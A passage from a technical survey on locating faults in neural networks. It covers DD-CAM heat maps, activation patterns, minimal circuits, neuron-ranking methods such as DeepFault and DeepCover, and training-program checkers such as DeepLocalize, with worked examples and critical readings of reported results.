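Khadka and colleagues apply the first question to image classifiers to improve *class activation maps*, heat maps that show which regions of a picture contributed to the predicted class. They think the usual methods clutter the heat map by combining all the feature maps or patches from the last stage of the network. Their method, DD-CAM, runs a search to narrow down the feature maps or patches and combines only those that remain.

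The method first runs the network on the whole image and stores the activations at the last stage. Each test then sets some of them to zero and reruns only the layers that follow. The remaining activations are sufficient if the predicted class stays the same. The search divides the activations into groups and tests only complements, which means it removes one group and keeps the rest. After every successful cut, it divides the remaining activations into halves again.

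In convolutional networks, the units are the feature maps of the final convolutional layer. In vision transformers, they are the 196 *patch tokens*, the lists of numbers that represent the patches, as they enter the final block of layers. The search never removes the class token, from which the network computes its answer. By the final block, the class token has already collected information from all the patches, so the network may need very few patch tokens there even if it relied on most of the picture earlier.

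Once the search has found a 1-minimal set, DD-CAM removes each of its units in turn and measures how far the score of the predicted class falls. If δᵢ is the drop for unit i, its weight in the heat map is

wᵢ = δᵢ / (δ₁ + δ₂ + … )

where the sum runs over the whole set. This formula can hide units that the prediction needs. A feature map may do nothing for the predicted class but lower the score of its closest rival. Removing it changes the prediction, so it belongs to the set, but its δ is zero and it leaves no trace in the heat map. For debugging, the list of units is therefore more informative than the picture.

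Khadka and colleagues tested DD-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with eight models: three convolutional networks with a single layer after the feature maps, three with several layers after them, and two vision transformers. They compared it with seven other methods on six measures. The table shows four of these measures and the running time. Each cell gives DD-CAM's average, then the best result of any other method. In the last row, the second figure is instead for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that needs no search.

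| Measure | One layer follows | Several layers follow | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence lost when the heat map replaces the image (lower is better) | 0.139 / 0.151 | 0.161 / 0.168 | 0.083 / 0.138 |
| Share of images for which this raises confidence | 0.467 / 0.437 | 0.312 / 0.311 | 0.600 / 0.425 |
| Confidence lost when the highlighted regions are masked (higher is better) | 0.387 / 0.382 | 0.542 / 0.540 | 0.398 / 0.395 |
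| Combined score (higher is better) | 0.809 / 0.801 | 0.787 / 0.775 | 0.799 / 0.810 |
| Seconds per image, DD-CAM / Grad-CAM | 1.54 / 0.02 | 1.83 / 0.01 | 1.93 / 0.04 |

DD-CAM came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but often by very little. The lead of 0.312 over 0.311 amounts to about one image in 2,000. Khadka and colleagues report averages over five runs without a measure of spread, so it is hard to tell which small leads would hold if the experiments were repeated. The differences are larger for vision transformers, where several older methods do badly.

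DD-CAM is 45 to 170 times slower than Grad-CAM, but its speed is typical of methods that remove units. On the first group of networks, it takes almost exactly as long as Ablation-CAM, as expected, since both remove every feature map once.

A second experiment used 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormal area. Khadka and colleagues scored each method by dividing the area shared by its heat map and the box by the total area the two covered. DD-CAM scored 0.263, followed by Recipro-CAM at 0.181, while Grad-CAM scored 0.060. On average, DD-CAM highlighted 69% of the boxed area, but only 31% of what it highlighted was inside a box.

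Agreement with radiologists is an ambiguous measure for someone looking for faults. If a network recognises pneumonia by a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate heat map should highlight the label and miss the radiologists' box. A high score therefore requires both a good map and a network that relies on the right part of the image. Khadka and colleagues didn't test whether DD-CAM helps find faults, and they mention model debugging only as future work.

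### Why one pass may not be enough

For the three networks with a single final layer, Khadka and colleagues replace delta debugging with a shorter procedure. In these networks, the amount each feature map adds to a class's score doesn't depend on the other feature maps. They argue that testing each feature map once is therefore enough, and still gives a 1-minimal result.

This is wrong if contributions can be negative. In a counterexample that is not from their paper, three feature maps add +2, +3 and −4 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, so the lead is 1.

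1. Without the first, the lead would be −1 and the prediction would change, so the pass keeps it.
2. Without the second, the lead would be −2, so the pass keeps it too.
3. Without the third, the lead rises to 5, so the pass drops it.

The pass ends with the first two remaining. With the third gone, the first can also be removed, because the second alone gives a lead of 3, so the result is not 1-minimal. This can happen in these networks because the weights of the final layer can be negative.

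*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves only a weaker guarantee for a single pass when the test is not monotone. The pass visits a set with at least one indispensable part, but it may end with a different set. In the example, the full set of three has an indispensable part, but the final pair doesn't, because either of its members can be removed on its own.

With only two classes, testing the feature maps in order of their contribution, starting with the most negative, would solve the problem. The pass would drop the map contributing −4, then the one contributing +2, and keep the one contributing +3. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a feature map can increase the lead over one rival while reducing the lead over another, so no single order fits every rival. The simpler remedy is to repeat the pass until nothing changes.

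### Neurons that are reliably on or off for a class

The searches so far start from a single failing case, whereas a *neural activation pattern* describes a whole class. It lists the neurons that are on (have a positive activation) for nearly all examples of the class, and those that are off for nearly all of them. In the McGill University master's thesis *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining*, Xu (2024) puts a neuron on the "on" list if it is on for at least a share δ of the class's training examples, and on the "off" list if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them.

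One of Xu's examples has six neurons and two classes of ten data points each. Across the first class, neurons 1, 4 and 6 are always on, neurons 3 and 5 are always off, and neuron 2 varies. Across the second class, neurons 2 and 5 are always on, neurons 3 and 4 are always off, and neurons 1 and 6 vary.

The first pattern lists five neurons, more than it takes to tell the classes apart. Neuron 3, for instance, is off in all twenty points. An engineer could shrink the pattern by dropping one neuron at a time, as long as no point of the other class matches what remains. Trying the neurons in order from 1 to 6 leaves only "neuron 5 is off". The reverse order leaves only "neuron 4 is on", and both results are 1-minimal.

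Twenty points cannot show that such a short pattern holds for new inputs. The engineer needs a verifier to check whether every matching input in a stated range receives the class in question. The search frees one neuron at a time and keeps it free if the proof still succeeds, because a shorter pattern lets the proof cover more inputs. One pass is enough, as with verified sets of input units.

Xu argues that activation patterns are a better basis for proofs than the usual small range around one image. In a 2021 competition for verifiers, the largest change that proofs had to cover was 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two images of the same digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differ by more than that in at least one pixel. Such a proof therefore covers no other MNIST image of the same digit, whereas most images of a digit can share one activation pattern.

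The table shows how many of MNIST's 10,000 test images, totaled across the ten digits, followed the patterns Xu found in a small network.

| δ | Images that follow the pattern of their own digit | Matches with the pattern of another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter because it allows more neurons onto the lists, and an image has to match all of them. If a pattern has 100 neurons and each independently matches 99% of the images, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the images match the entire pattern.

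Even at δ = 1, most of the listed neurons reveal little about the digit, because each digit's pattern shares between 93% and 98% of its neurons with another digit's pattern. Some images that the network misreads also follow the pattern of the wrong digit. One is a 5 that the network reads as a 0, and Xu concedes that a person could hardly recognise it as a 5 either. An engineer who relies on patterns to detect unusual internal states would miss such failures, because the state is normal for the wrong digit.

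### Using activation patterns to guide image reduction

Xu also shrinks the images themselves, using a version of ddmin that blackens groups of pixels. When it can blacken any of several groups, it chooses the one that leaves the network most confident. In the first experiment, the only condition was that the network still recognised the digit. Usually just a few scattered pixels were left, and the network's confidence was between 11% and 13%, barely above the 10% of a random guess among ten digits. Requiring a confidence of 20%, 30% or 40% preserved more of the digit.

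In the next experiment, every neuron had to stay on or off as it was for the original image. The reduced images kept most of their strokes, with small holes in the thicker ones, and remained easy to read. Xu also reduced the same images with a confidence threshold equal to the network's confidence in these results, and some of those images lost large parts of the digit.

Xu concludes that activation patterns capture features that are meaningful to people. The evidence is a selection of example images that Xu judged by eye. A simpler explanation is that few pixels can be removed when the state of every neuron must stay fixed, and a digit that keeps most of its pixels is easy to read whatever the network has learned.

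Xu used only images that the network had classified correctly, but an engineer could impose the experiment's condition when debugging a wrong answer. This would make it harder for the search to drift to a different cause of the same wrong class, but it would leave a larger remainder. Fixing only the neurons in a shorter pattern would be a compromise.

### How hard it is to find a minimal circuit

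A circuit, as the term was used earlier for language models, is a sufficient set of a network's own components. Researchers usually want small circuits, and Adolfi and colleagues study how hard these are to find in simple layered networks, with single neurons as units. They show that deciding whether any circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's answer on one input is *NP-complete*. This means that no known method solves every such problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

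Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in networks with few layers, and so is finding an approximately smallest one, under any of the five definitions of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues consider. Finding a small set of neurons to patch, or a small set whose removal changes the answer, is just as hard. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder still. These results describe the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

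None of this contradicts ddmin's guarantee, which covers only the removal of single units. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit minimal if no smaller subset of its neurons works, no matter how many neurons are removed at once. They leave open how hard it is to find such a circuit when it can be any size.

They do offer an easier goal, the *quasi-minimal* circuit, in which at least one neuron is known to be indispensable. The reasoning is the same as for dd. If a search switches off the neurons one after another, the answer must change at some step. Repeated halving finds such a step in about log₂ N tests for N neurons, or ten tests for 1,000 neurons. However, the circuit may still contain 700 neurons, and 699 of them could be superfluous.

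Once an engineer has a short list of suspect neurons, they can check whether switching off any combination of them changes the network's answer. The time this takes depends mainly on the length of the list, not on the size of the network. For ten neurons, there are 1,024 combinations to check.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components feed into an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first component equals x₂, the second and third equal x₁, the fourth and fifth are 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and the sixth is always 0. The network's output therefore equals x₂.

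| Degree | No circuit of this kind allows | Example | Tests for N components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | The removal of one particular component | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Of the order of log N |
| Locally minimal (1-minimal) | The removal of any single component | 1, 2, 3 | At worst of the order of N² |
| Subset-minimal | The removal of any group of components | 2, 4 | N, if the test is monotone |
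| Cardinally minimal | A smaller circuit anywhere in the network | 1 | Can grow exponentially |

In the second row, removing component 2 or 3 alone changes the output, but removing both leaves component 1, which is correct by itself.

### What the newer methods guarantee

Most circuit searches test a circuit on a sample of inputs, with one replacement value for the removed units. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input within a small distance of a sampled one. They feed the same input to the network and to a copy reduced to the circuit, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. The table compares circuits found by sampling with those found by proof. Both searches make a single pass and set the removed units to zero.

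| Task | Time, sampling | Units, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold for the whole range | Time, proofs | Units, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 50 min | 19.2 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 10 min | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 17 min | 29.6 |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 3 min | 6.8 |

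A circuit that matches the network on the sampled images often stops matching it when those images change slightly, so an engineer shouldn't assume that it explains similar failures. The proven circuits match the network over the whole range by construction and are only slightly larger than the sampled ones.

In a second kind of proof, the replacement values can be any that the removed units take in the full network on some input in the range. Depending on the task, 38% to 58% of the circuits that the search found using zeros passed this stricter test, compared with 33% to 63% of those it found using averages, so neither replacement was clearly more reliable.

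Combining the two proofs makes the test monotone if the range for the removed units includes the range for the inputs and also covers mixtures of values from different inputs. A single pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit, and the example with +2, +3 and −4 cannot arise.

The combined test also lets researchers estimate how much larger a circuit is than the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal spoils every circuit. Under a monotone test, every circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, for the same reason that repair sets overlap with sufficient sets. If component 4 is a blocking set by itself and components 7 and 9 form another, every circuit must contain 4 and at least one of 7 and 9, so it has at least two components. The team searched for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit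 from a single pass matched the minimum size implied by the blocking sets, which proves that no smaller one exists.

These guarantees apply to small image networks with individual neurons or convolutional filters as units. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the largest current models. Their circuits also reproduce the network's normal outputs, so an engineer studying a failure would have to replace their test with one that checks for the wrong answer.

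### When the verifier is at fault

All these proofs rely on the verifier, a complicated program that can itself have bugs. In the 2021 competition, several verifiers gave contradictory answers to the same question about the same network. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) applies delta debugging to this problem, but it shrinks the network and leaves the question unchanged. A smaller network counts as "fail" if the suspect verifier still contradicts a second, trusted one, or gives a counterexample that is demonstrably wrong.

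The tool replaces the non-linear functions in a layer with linear ones so that it can merge the layer with the next. It also merges pairs of neurons. With each change, it tries to preserve the network's output on the counterexample. The reduced network no longer does its original job, but this doesn't matter because the fault is in the verifier.

On 13 contradictory cases from the competition, the tool removed an average of 96.8% of the neurons. It reduced the largest network from 9,326 neurons to 12. Elsaleh and Katz warn of a "flip", in which shrinking the network makes the suspect verifier right and the trusted one wrong, so the search ends up with a bug in the trusted verifier. They consider this unlikely and suggest using several trusted verifiers that have to agree.

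## Comparison with ranking neurons by pass and fail statistics

A search for a minimal failing pattern modifies a single failing case. *Spectrum-based fault localisation* instead records which parts of a program or network are active in each of many unmodified cases, then ranks the parts by how closely their activity coincides with failure.

### Scoring the lines of a program

In *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization* (2002), Jones, Harrold and Stasko coloured each statement of a program according to the passed and failed tests that executed it. The formula behind the colours is now called Tarantula. Another common formula, Ochiai, comes from a 1957 study of sole fish in Japanese waters.

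Suppose F tests fail and P tests pass. If f of the failing tests and p of the passing tests execute a certain statement, its suspiciousness score is

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Tarantula and Ochiai scores both lie between 0 and 1. Tarantula gives 0.5 to a statement that runs equally often in failing and passing tests. It gives 1 to any statement that runs only in failing tests, even if it runs in just one failing test out of a hundred. Ochiai gives that statement 0.1, because the other 99 failing tests don't run it.

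Kapugama (2026), in *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, gives the example of a five-line function that should count the letters "a" and "e" in a word. One line mistakenly looks for "a" and "d", so the function returns 2 for "accurate" instead of 3. Kapugama runs ddmin on the word and keeps every input it tries. "Accurate", "rate", "te" and "e" fail, and "accu", "ra" and "t" pass.

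The function executes the faulty line on all seven words, but it also executes the lines that set the counter to zero, start the loop and return the result. These four lines tie for first place, with a Tarantula score of 0.5 and an Ochiai score of 0.76. Only the line that adds 1 to the counter scores lower. In this case the shrunken input is the better clue, because a programmer can see from the single letter "e" what the function misses.

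Kapugama tried the method on 136 small programs. When the method scored only statements, a programmer would typically have had to read about half the lines to reach the fault, which is no better than chance. Also scoring whether each condition was true or false, and averaging the two scores, reduced this to 19% of the lines with the best formulas.

Ties are a problem in larger collections too. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) links suspicious statements that depend on one another. It reports that Ochiai ranked the fault first in 49% of the 1,720 cases where the fault was in the largest linked group, and in 3% of the 164 cases where it was in a smaller group. The best predictor of success was how many statements shared the fault's score.

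### What counts as active in a network

A network computes every neuron on every input, so counting how often each one runs would give them all the same score. Researchers instead count a neuron as active when its output is above a threshold, often zero. In the formulas, f is the number of wrong answers for which the neuron was active, and p is the number of right answers for which it was active.

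The threshold discards the size of a neuron's output, so with a threshold of zero, outputs of 0.01 and 10 count the same. A neuron that causes failures by staying off gets a score of zero, the lowest possible, because it is active in no failing run. An engineer can catch such neurons by also scoring the "off" state as if it were a separate part.

The same approach can rank parts other than neurons. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies it to voxels, small cubes of space, to predict failures of models that control robots. Other researchers rank paths, which are chains of neurons through successive layers.

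### DeepFault

In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) ranked neurons in this way, to their knowledge for the first time. They used Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, D*, which is f³ / (p + F − f). They left out the input and output layers and scored each class separately. They took a high score to mean that training had not set the neuron's weights properly.

The experiments used three fully connected networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The digit networks were 95% to 96.6% accurate, so the least accurate one misclassified about 50 of the 1,000 or so test images of each digit. Each ranking is therefore based on a few dozen failures.

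Nobody knew which neurons in these networks were faulty, or whether any were, so Eniser and colleagues judged the rankings by how many failures each could help generate. They took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them to raise the activations of the top-ranked neurons, changing each pixel by at most 10% of its range. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the network still classified correctly when they targeted ten neurons.

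| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 30 neurons | 23 | 20 | 23 | 75 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 25 neurons | 40 | 23 | 26 | 86 |
| Digits, 8 layers of 20 neurons | 13 | 13 | 13 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, smallest network | 20 | 16 | 90 | 79 |

On the digits, all three formulas found neurons that were much more effective than random ones. The results were less consistent on CIFAR-10, where D* did no better than chance. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, Ochiai's neurons left 88% of the images correctly classified, compared with 91% for random neurons.

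This shows that raising the selected neurons causes errors, but not that their weights are badly trained. Suppose a well-trained neuron responds to the closed loop of a 6. It is on when the network misreads a 5 as a 6 and off for most other 5s, so it gets a high score for the digit 5. Raising its activation on a correctly read 5 pushes the answer towards 6, as it should. The fault may be that the training data contained too few 5s with a nearly closed curve.

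### Ranking paths instead of single neurons

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that DeepFault treats neurons separately although an error in one affects those it feeds. Their method has four steps:

1. For each image, divide the score of the predicted class among the neurons, working back from the output. Each neuron receives a share, called its *relevance*, in proportion to what it contributed. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, they get 0.6 and 0.2.
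2. In each layer, keep the smallest group of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the class's score.
3. Count how often these neurons have an output above zero in right and wrong answers, and compute their suspiciousness scores.
4. Take the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer and join them into a path.

Hashemifar and colleagues also judged their method by the failures it could generate. They altered correctly classified images to activate the path one layer at a time, while keeping the earlier layers active. Their networks were the same sizes as Eniser and colleagues' six. With 50 neurons and Tarantula, the smallest CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 21% of the images altered by their method and 49% of those altered by DeepFault. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 31% and 86%.

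The altered images also differed more from the originals, at least on the digits. With ten neurons, the total pixel change was more than twice as large as with DeepFault. Some of the additional errors may therefore come from stronger distortion rather than a better choice of neurons.

The paper's main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault and 60.61% for a version that activates the whole path at once. The rate seems to be the share of misclassified images that activated the neurons the method had selected. It can't be the share of altered images that the network got wrong, because DeepFault with Ochiai has a rate of 100% on the largest CIFAR-10 network with ten neurons selected, although the network still classified 99% of the altered images correctly.

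The comparison also depends heavily on the formula. The main result uses the best formula for each method. The table gives averages over all 18 combinations of network and number of neurons, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Method | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|
| Paths, activated layer by layer | 97% | 61% |
| DeepFault | 34% | 90% |

The order of the two methods reverses with the Ochiai formula. The rate also rises as more neurons are selected. When ten neurons were selected in the digit networks, whose layers have only 20 to 30 neurons, every method reached at least 99.9% with every formula.

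### A faster ranking for one class

Rashedi and Schupp (2025), in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, reduced the time needed to compute the scores by counting active neurons in only one layer and processing the whole layer at once instead of neuron by neuron. On 1,280 digit images, scoring took 0.26 seconds for a network with eight layers of 20 neurons, compared with 3.72 seconds for the original DeepFault program. For ten layers of 100 neurons, the times were 0.25 and 27.09 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors the new version because DeepFault scored every layer.

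Rashedi and Schupp also tried to make MobileNet-V3, a compact image classifier, assign images to a chosen class by altering 9,000 CIFAR-10 images from the other nine classes. When they selected neurons from a very early layer, 6.70% of the images ended up in the chosen class, less than the 10% expected from random guessing. When they used a much deeper layer, the share was 60.22%, but the whole process took 28.5 seconds instead of 12.3.

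It is unclear why the scores should identify neurons that lead to the chosen class. The published algorithm computes them from images that belong to that class, so its failing runs are images of the class that the network misclassified. The altered images are meant to cause the opposite error, where the network assigns an image of another class to the chosen one.

### An example with 200 runs

An artificial example with known causes shows what a ranking can miss. Suppose an engineer runs a network 200 times, and each of the four on/off combinations of neurons A and B occurs in 50 runs. Neuron C is irrelevant and is on in half the runs of each combination. Neuron M is on exactly when the network fails, but no later neuron uses its output, so changing it does nothing.

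Suppose first that the network fails when A and B are both on, which happens in 50 runs. A is on in all 50 of them and in 50 of the passing runs. The Ochiai scores are

A and B: 50 / √(50 × 100) ≈ 0.71

C: 25 / √(50 × 100) ≈ 0.35

M: 50 / √(50 × 50) = 1

The ranking separates A and B from C but puts M first. Real networks contain neurons like M, because any neuron that receives the same signals as the output may correlate with the failure without contributing to it.

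The engineer takes a single failing run in which all four neurons are on. Switching off either A or B alone makes the failure disappear, while switching off C or M changes nothing. The minimal failing pattern is therefore A and B, and each of them is a repair set by itself.

Now suppose the network fails when exactly one of A and B is on, which happens in 100 runs. A is on in 50 of these runs and in 50 passing runs, so its score is 50 / √(100 × 100) = 0.5. B and C also score 0.5. Tarantula gives all three neurons 0.5 too. The table shows the scores and the effect of switching off each neuron in a failing run where it is on.

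| Neuron | Ochiai, failure needs both | Switched off | Ochiai, failure needs exactly one | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | Pass | 0.5 | Pass |
| B | 0.71 | Pass | 0.5 | Pass |
| C | 0.35 | Fail | 0.5 | Fail |
| M | 1.0 | Fail | 1.0 | Fail |

A minimal-set search returns A in a failing run with A on and B off, and B in a failing run with B on and A off. Neither search reveals the rule that connects them. To find it, the engineer has to go back to the run with A on and insert B's value from a passing run in which both were on. That also makes the failure disappear, so the failure depends on whether A and B differ.

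A ranking can find the rule if it scores pairs of neurons. The state "A on and B off" occurs in 50 failing runs and no passing ones, so its Ochiai score is 0.71. But a network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, each with four on-off combinations, which makes nearly two million states. With only a few dozen failures, many of these states would score highly by chance.

### What each method costs

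| | Ranking | Minimal-set search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Many runs with known verdicts | One failing case and a test |
| Forward passes | One per test input | Many per failure |
| Failures covered | All those in the test set | One |
| Result | A score for every part | A set that is enough for the failure |
| Evidence | The part is active when the network fails | The failure disappears without the part |

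For a digit network that misclassifies 340 of 10,000 test images, a ranking takes 10,000 *forward passes*, or runs of the network from input to output, and scores all neurons for all 340 failures. If a search needs 100 tests per failure, the same failures take 34,000 passes, and ddmin can need far more in bad cases. The ranking can also process images in large batches, while most searches need the result of one test to choose the next.

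An engineer with only one bug report can start searching for a minimal failing pattern right away, whereas ranking neurons requires more runs, some of which must pass. One way to get these runs is Kapugama's idea of reusing the cases that ddmin tries, though these cases are all fragments of the same input and may not represent other failures.

A ranking can also shorten a search. The engineer takes the 20 highest-scoring neurons and switches them off one at a time and in groups to see which matter. This would eliminate M quickly. But when the failure needs exactly one of A and B, the list may miss both, because neither is more likely to rank highly than an irrelevant neuron.

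Even after either method gives a correct result, fixing the fault may take a lot of work. *Causal Testing* (2018) argues that finding the relevant line is often not enough to fix a program, and that a minimal failing input does not explain why the code is faulty.

### DeepCover ranks pixels, then builds a sufficient set

Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, combine the two approaches. Their tool, DeepCover, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the network's answer, whether right or wrong:

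1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and mask a random selection of pixels in each with the background colour. If the network still gives the original class, mask more pixels in the next copy, and otherwise fewer. This keeps the two outcomes roughly balanced.
2. For each pixel, count how often the class stayed the same and how often it changed, both with the pixel visible and with it masked. Calculate a score from the four counts, using Tarantula, Ochiai or one of two other formulas.
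3. Start with a completely masked image and restore the pixels in order of their scores until the network gives the original class again.

DeepCover masks pixels at random, so a pixel cannot get a high score just by occurring alongside the cause, as neuron M did. Two pixels that matter only in combination can still look irrelevant, like A and B when the failure needs exactly one of them.

The resulting set is sufficient, but Sun and colleagues point out that it may not be minimal, because a pixel restored early can become unnecessary once others are back. They expect little such redundancy, and an engineer could remove it by running ddmin on the set. The last step, restoring pixels one by one, may take thousands of tests for a 224 by 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels. By the same reasoning as for dd, repeated halving takes about 16 tests to find a point in the ranking where the class returns,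 though it may not be the earliest such point.

Sun and colleagues compared DeepCover with other tools on 1,000 photographs. For nearly 40% of them, DeepCover found a set of at most 10% of the pixels, or up to 5,000 pixels, that was enough to preserve the class. The next-best tool, Extremal, did so for about half as many. Using 200 masked copies instead of 2,000 enlarged DeepCover's sets by an average of only 3% of all pixels.

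Such a set can reveal a problem behind a correct answer. The network correctly labelled a photograph "cowboy hat", but the set of pixels DeepCover found lay on the face beneath the hat.

DeepCover also did well in two experiments where the right answer was known. In one, Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 other pictures, all of which the networks then labelled "red panda". They counted a success if the area shared by the pasted part and the top-ranked pixels was at least half of the total area they covered. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7% of the pictures and Extremal in 70.7%. When they raised the threshold from half to 70%, DeepCover succeeded in only 9.8%, while RISE, which also masks pixels at random, succeeded in 25.7%.

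The other experiment used a face-recognition network with a *Trojan*, a hidden behaviour an attacker had trained into it. The network misbehaved whenever a small square appeared in the corner of the picture. In 80% of the pictures, the top-ranked 8% of pixels matched the square by the same half-overlap criterion. This is a real failure with a known trigger, but the fault is in the weights the attacker changed, which ranking pixels does not locate.

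### Comparisons on the same faults

For ordinary programs, *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) compares the two approaches directly. It tests Tarantula against four other methods on the same faulty programs. According to *How to Evaluate Statistical Fault Localization*, one of the four was Cause-Transitions, Cleve and Zeller's search for the moments when a failure's cause moves from one variable to another. The 2005 paper reports that Tarantula was consistently more effective than all four and about as fast as the fastest of them. Ranking thus did better than a search that intervened in the program's state, at least at pointing to a faulty line.

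No published study seems to have made this comparison for neural networks. Eniser and colleagues compared their rankings with randomly chosen neurons. Rashedi and Schupp compared theirs with DeepFault, as did Hashemifar and colleagues. None of these studies included a minimal-set search or a known fault to find.

Ranking and the search for a minimal failing pattern could be compared on a Trojan if the attacker changed only a few known neurons. Ranking would use many pictures with and without the square that triggers the Trojan, the search would start from a single picture with it, and both results could be checked against the changed neurons. This test would favour ranking, however, because a neuron that responds only to the square is on in the failing runs and off in the others, which is the easiest pattern for Tarantula and Ochiai to detect.

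## Comparison with tracing the training program

Ranking neurons and shrinking a failing case both start from a trained network, but the fault may lie in the program that trained it. That program uses a *loss function*, a formula for how far an answer is from the correct one. After each *batch* of examples, the program changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. The *learning rate* controls the size of these changes. Common mistakes include choosing the wrong loss function or *activation function* (the function a neuron applies to its weighted sum), setting the learning rate too high, leaving out a layer, and training for too few *epochs* (passes through the training data).

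A minimal failing pattern depends only on the final weights, so it can't show which of these mistakes occurred. Suppose the toy mail filter gives "urgent" and "invoice" a weight of 0.6 each because training stopped too early, and a few more epochs would have lowered both to 0.4. The minimal failing pattern is those two words, and it would be the same if the cause were too few honest messages containing both words in the training mail. An engineer has to examine the training to tell the two causes apart.

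### DeepLocalize

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) describes a tool that checks a network's internal values while it trains. In one example, from the programming help site Stack Overflow, the accuracy of a network for reading handwritten digits stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. The programmer had chosen a loss function unsuited to classification and had left out the activation functions of both layers. Correcting these mistakes raised the accuracy to 96%.

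DeepLocalize runs its checks after every batch, in the order in which the training program computes the values:

1. From the first layer to the last, it checks each layer's output before and after the activation function.
2. It checks the loss and the accuracy.
3. From the last layer back to the first, it checks the latest changes to the weights and the weights themselves.

It looks for four symptoms:

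- A value is infinite or is not a valid number.
- The average of a layer's values is exactly zero in at least a quarter of the iterations.
- The average has not changed for 50 iterations.
- The loss has stopped falling and the accuracy has stopped rising.

The tool stops the run at the first symptom and reports the layer and the stage of the calculation where it occurred. For the digit network, it took about two seconds to report an error in the backward stage of layer 2. The programmer still had to work out that the calculation just before that stage is the loss function.

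Wardat and colleagues tested the tool on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub. It detected a problem in 34 of them and correctly located the fault in 21. Three checks built into Keras, a popular library for building networks, together detected a problem in 32 but located none of the faults. The tool's main advantage is therefore locating faults. Since all 40 programs were faulty, the test does not show how often the tool raises a false alarm.

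When the tool pointed to the wrong place, it was usually because an error in one layer had affected neighbouring layers. The tool also misses faults that produce no abnormal numbers. For example, it did not detect the fault in a network that was supposed to predict both negative and positive values, but whose last activation function turned every negative value into zero.

### Learned classifiers and mutations

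DeepDiagnosis, a successor to DeepLocalize, uses fixed rules to turn symptoms into suggested fixes. DeepFD instead uses classifiers that learn from examples. To build it, researchers took working training programs, introduced faults into each with up to five changes, and ran them all. They summarised every run in 160 numbers and trained three classifiers to recognise the faults. DeepFD can identify only the five kinds of fault it learned: a wrong loss function, optimiser (the method for updating the weights), learning rate, number of epochs or activation function.

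*An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (Wardat, Le and Dantas Cruz, 2023) presents Deep4Deep, a neural network that takes as input the values recorded in each epoch and the model's structure. It covers eight kinds of fault and can report several at once. On a digit program with a wrong loss function and an unsuitable optimiser, DeepDiagnosis reported only the loss function after 38 seconds, while Deep4Deep reported both faults but took 49 minutes.

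*Mutation-based* fault localisation changes one part of a faulty program or network at a time and checks whether failing tests now pass. If changes to a layer often make them pass, that layer is suspect. This resembles the search for a repair set, but it tries new values rather than values from a passing run. DeepFD instead mutates sound programs to obtain examples with known faults.

Mutating a trained network is quicker than mutating the training program, because each mutation of the program requires training a new network. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) that the usual mutations of trained networks, such as adding random noise to the weights, are not modelled on real faults.

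### Five ways of finding the same faults

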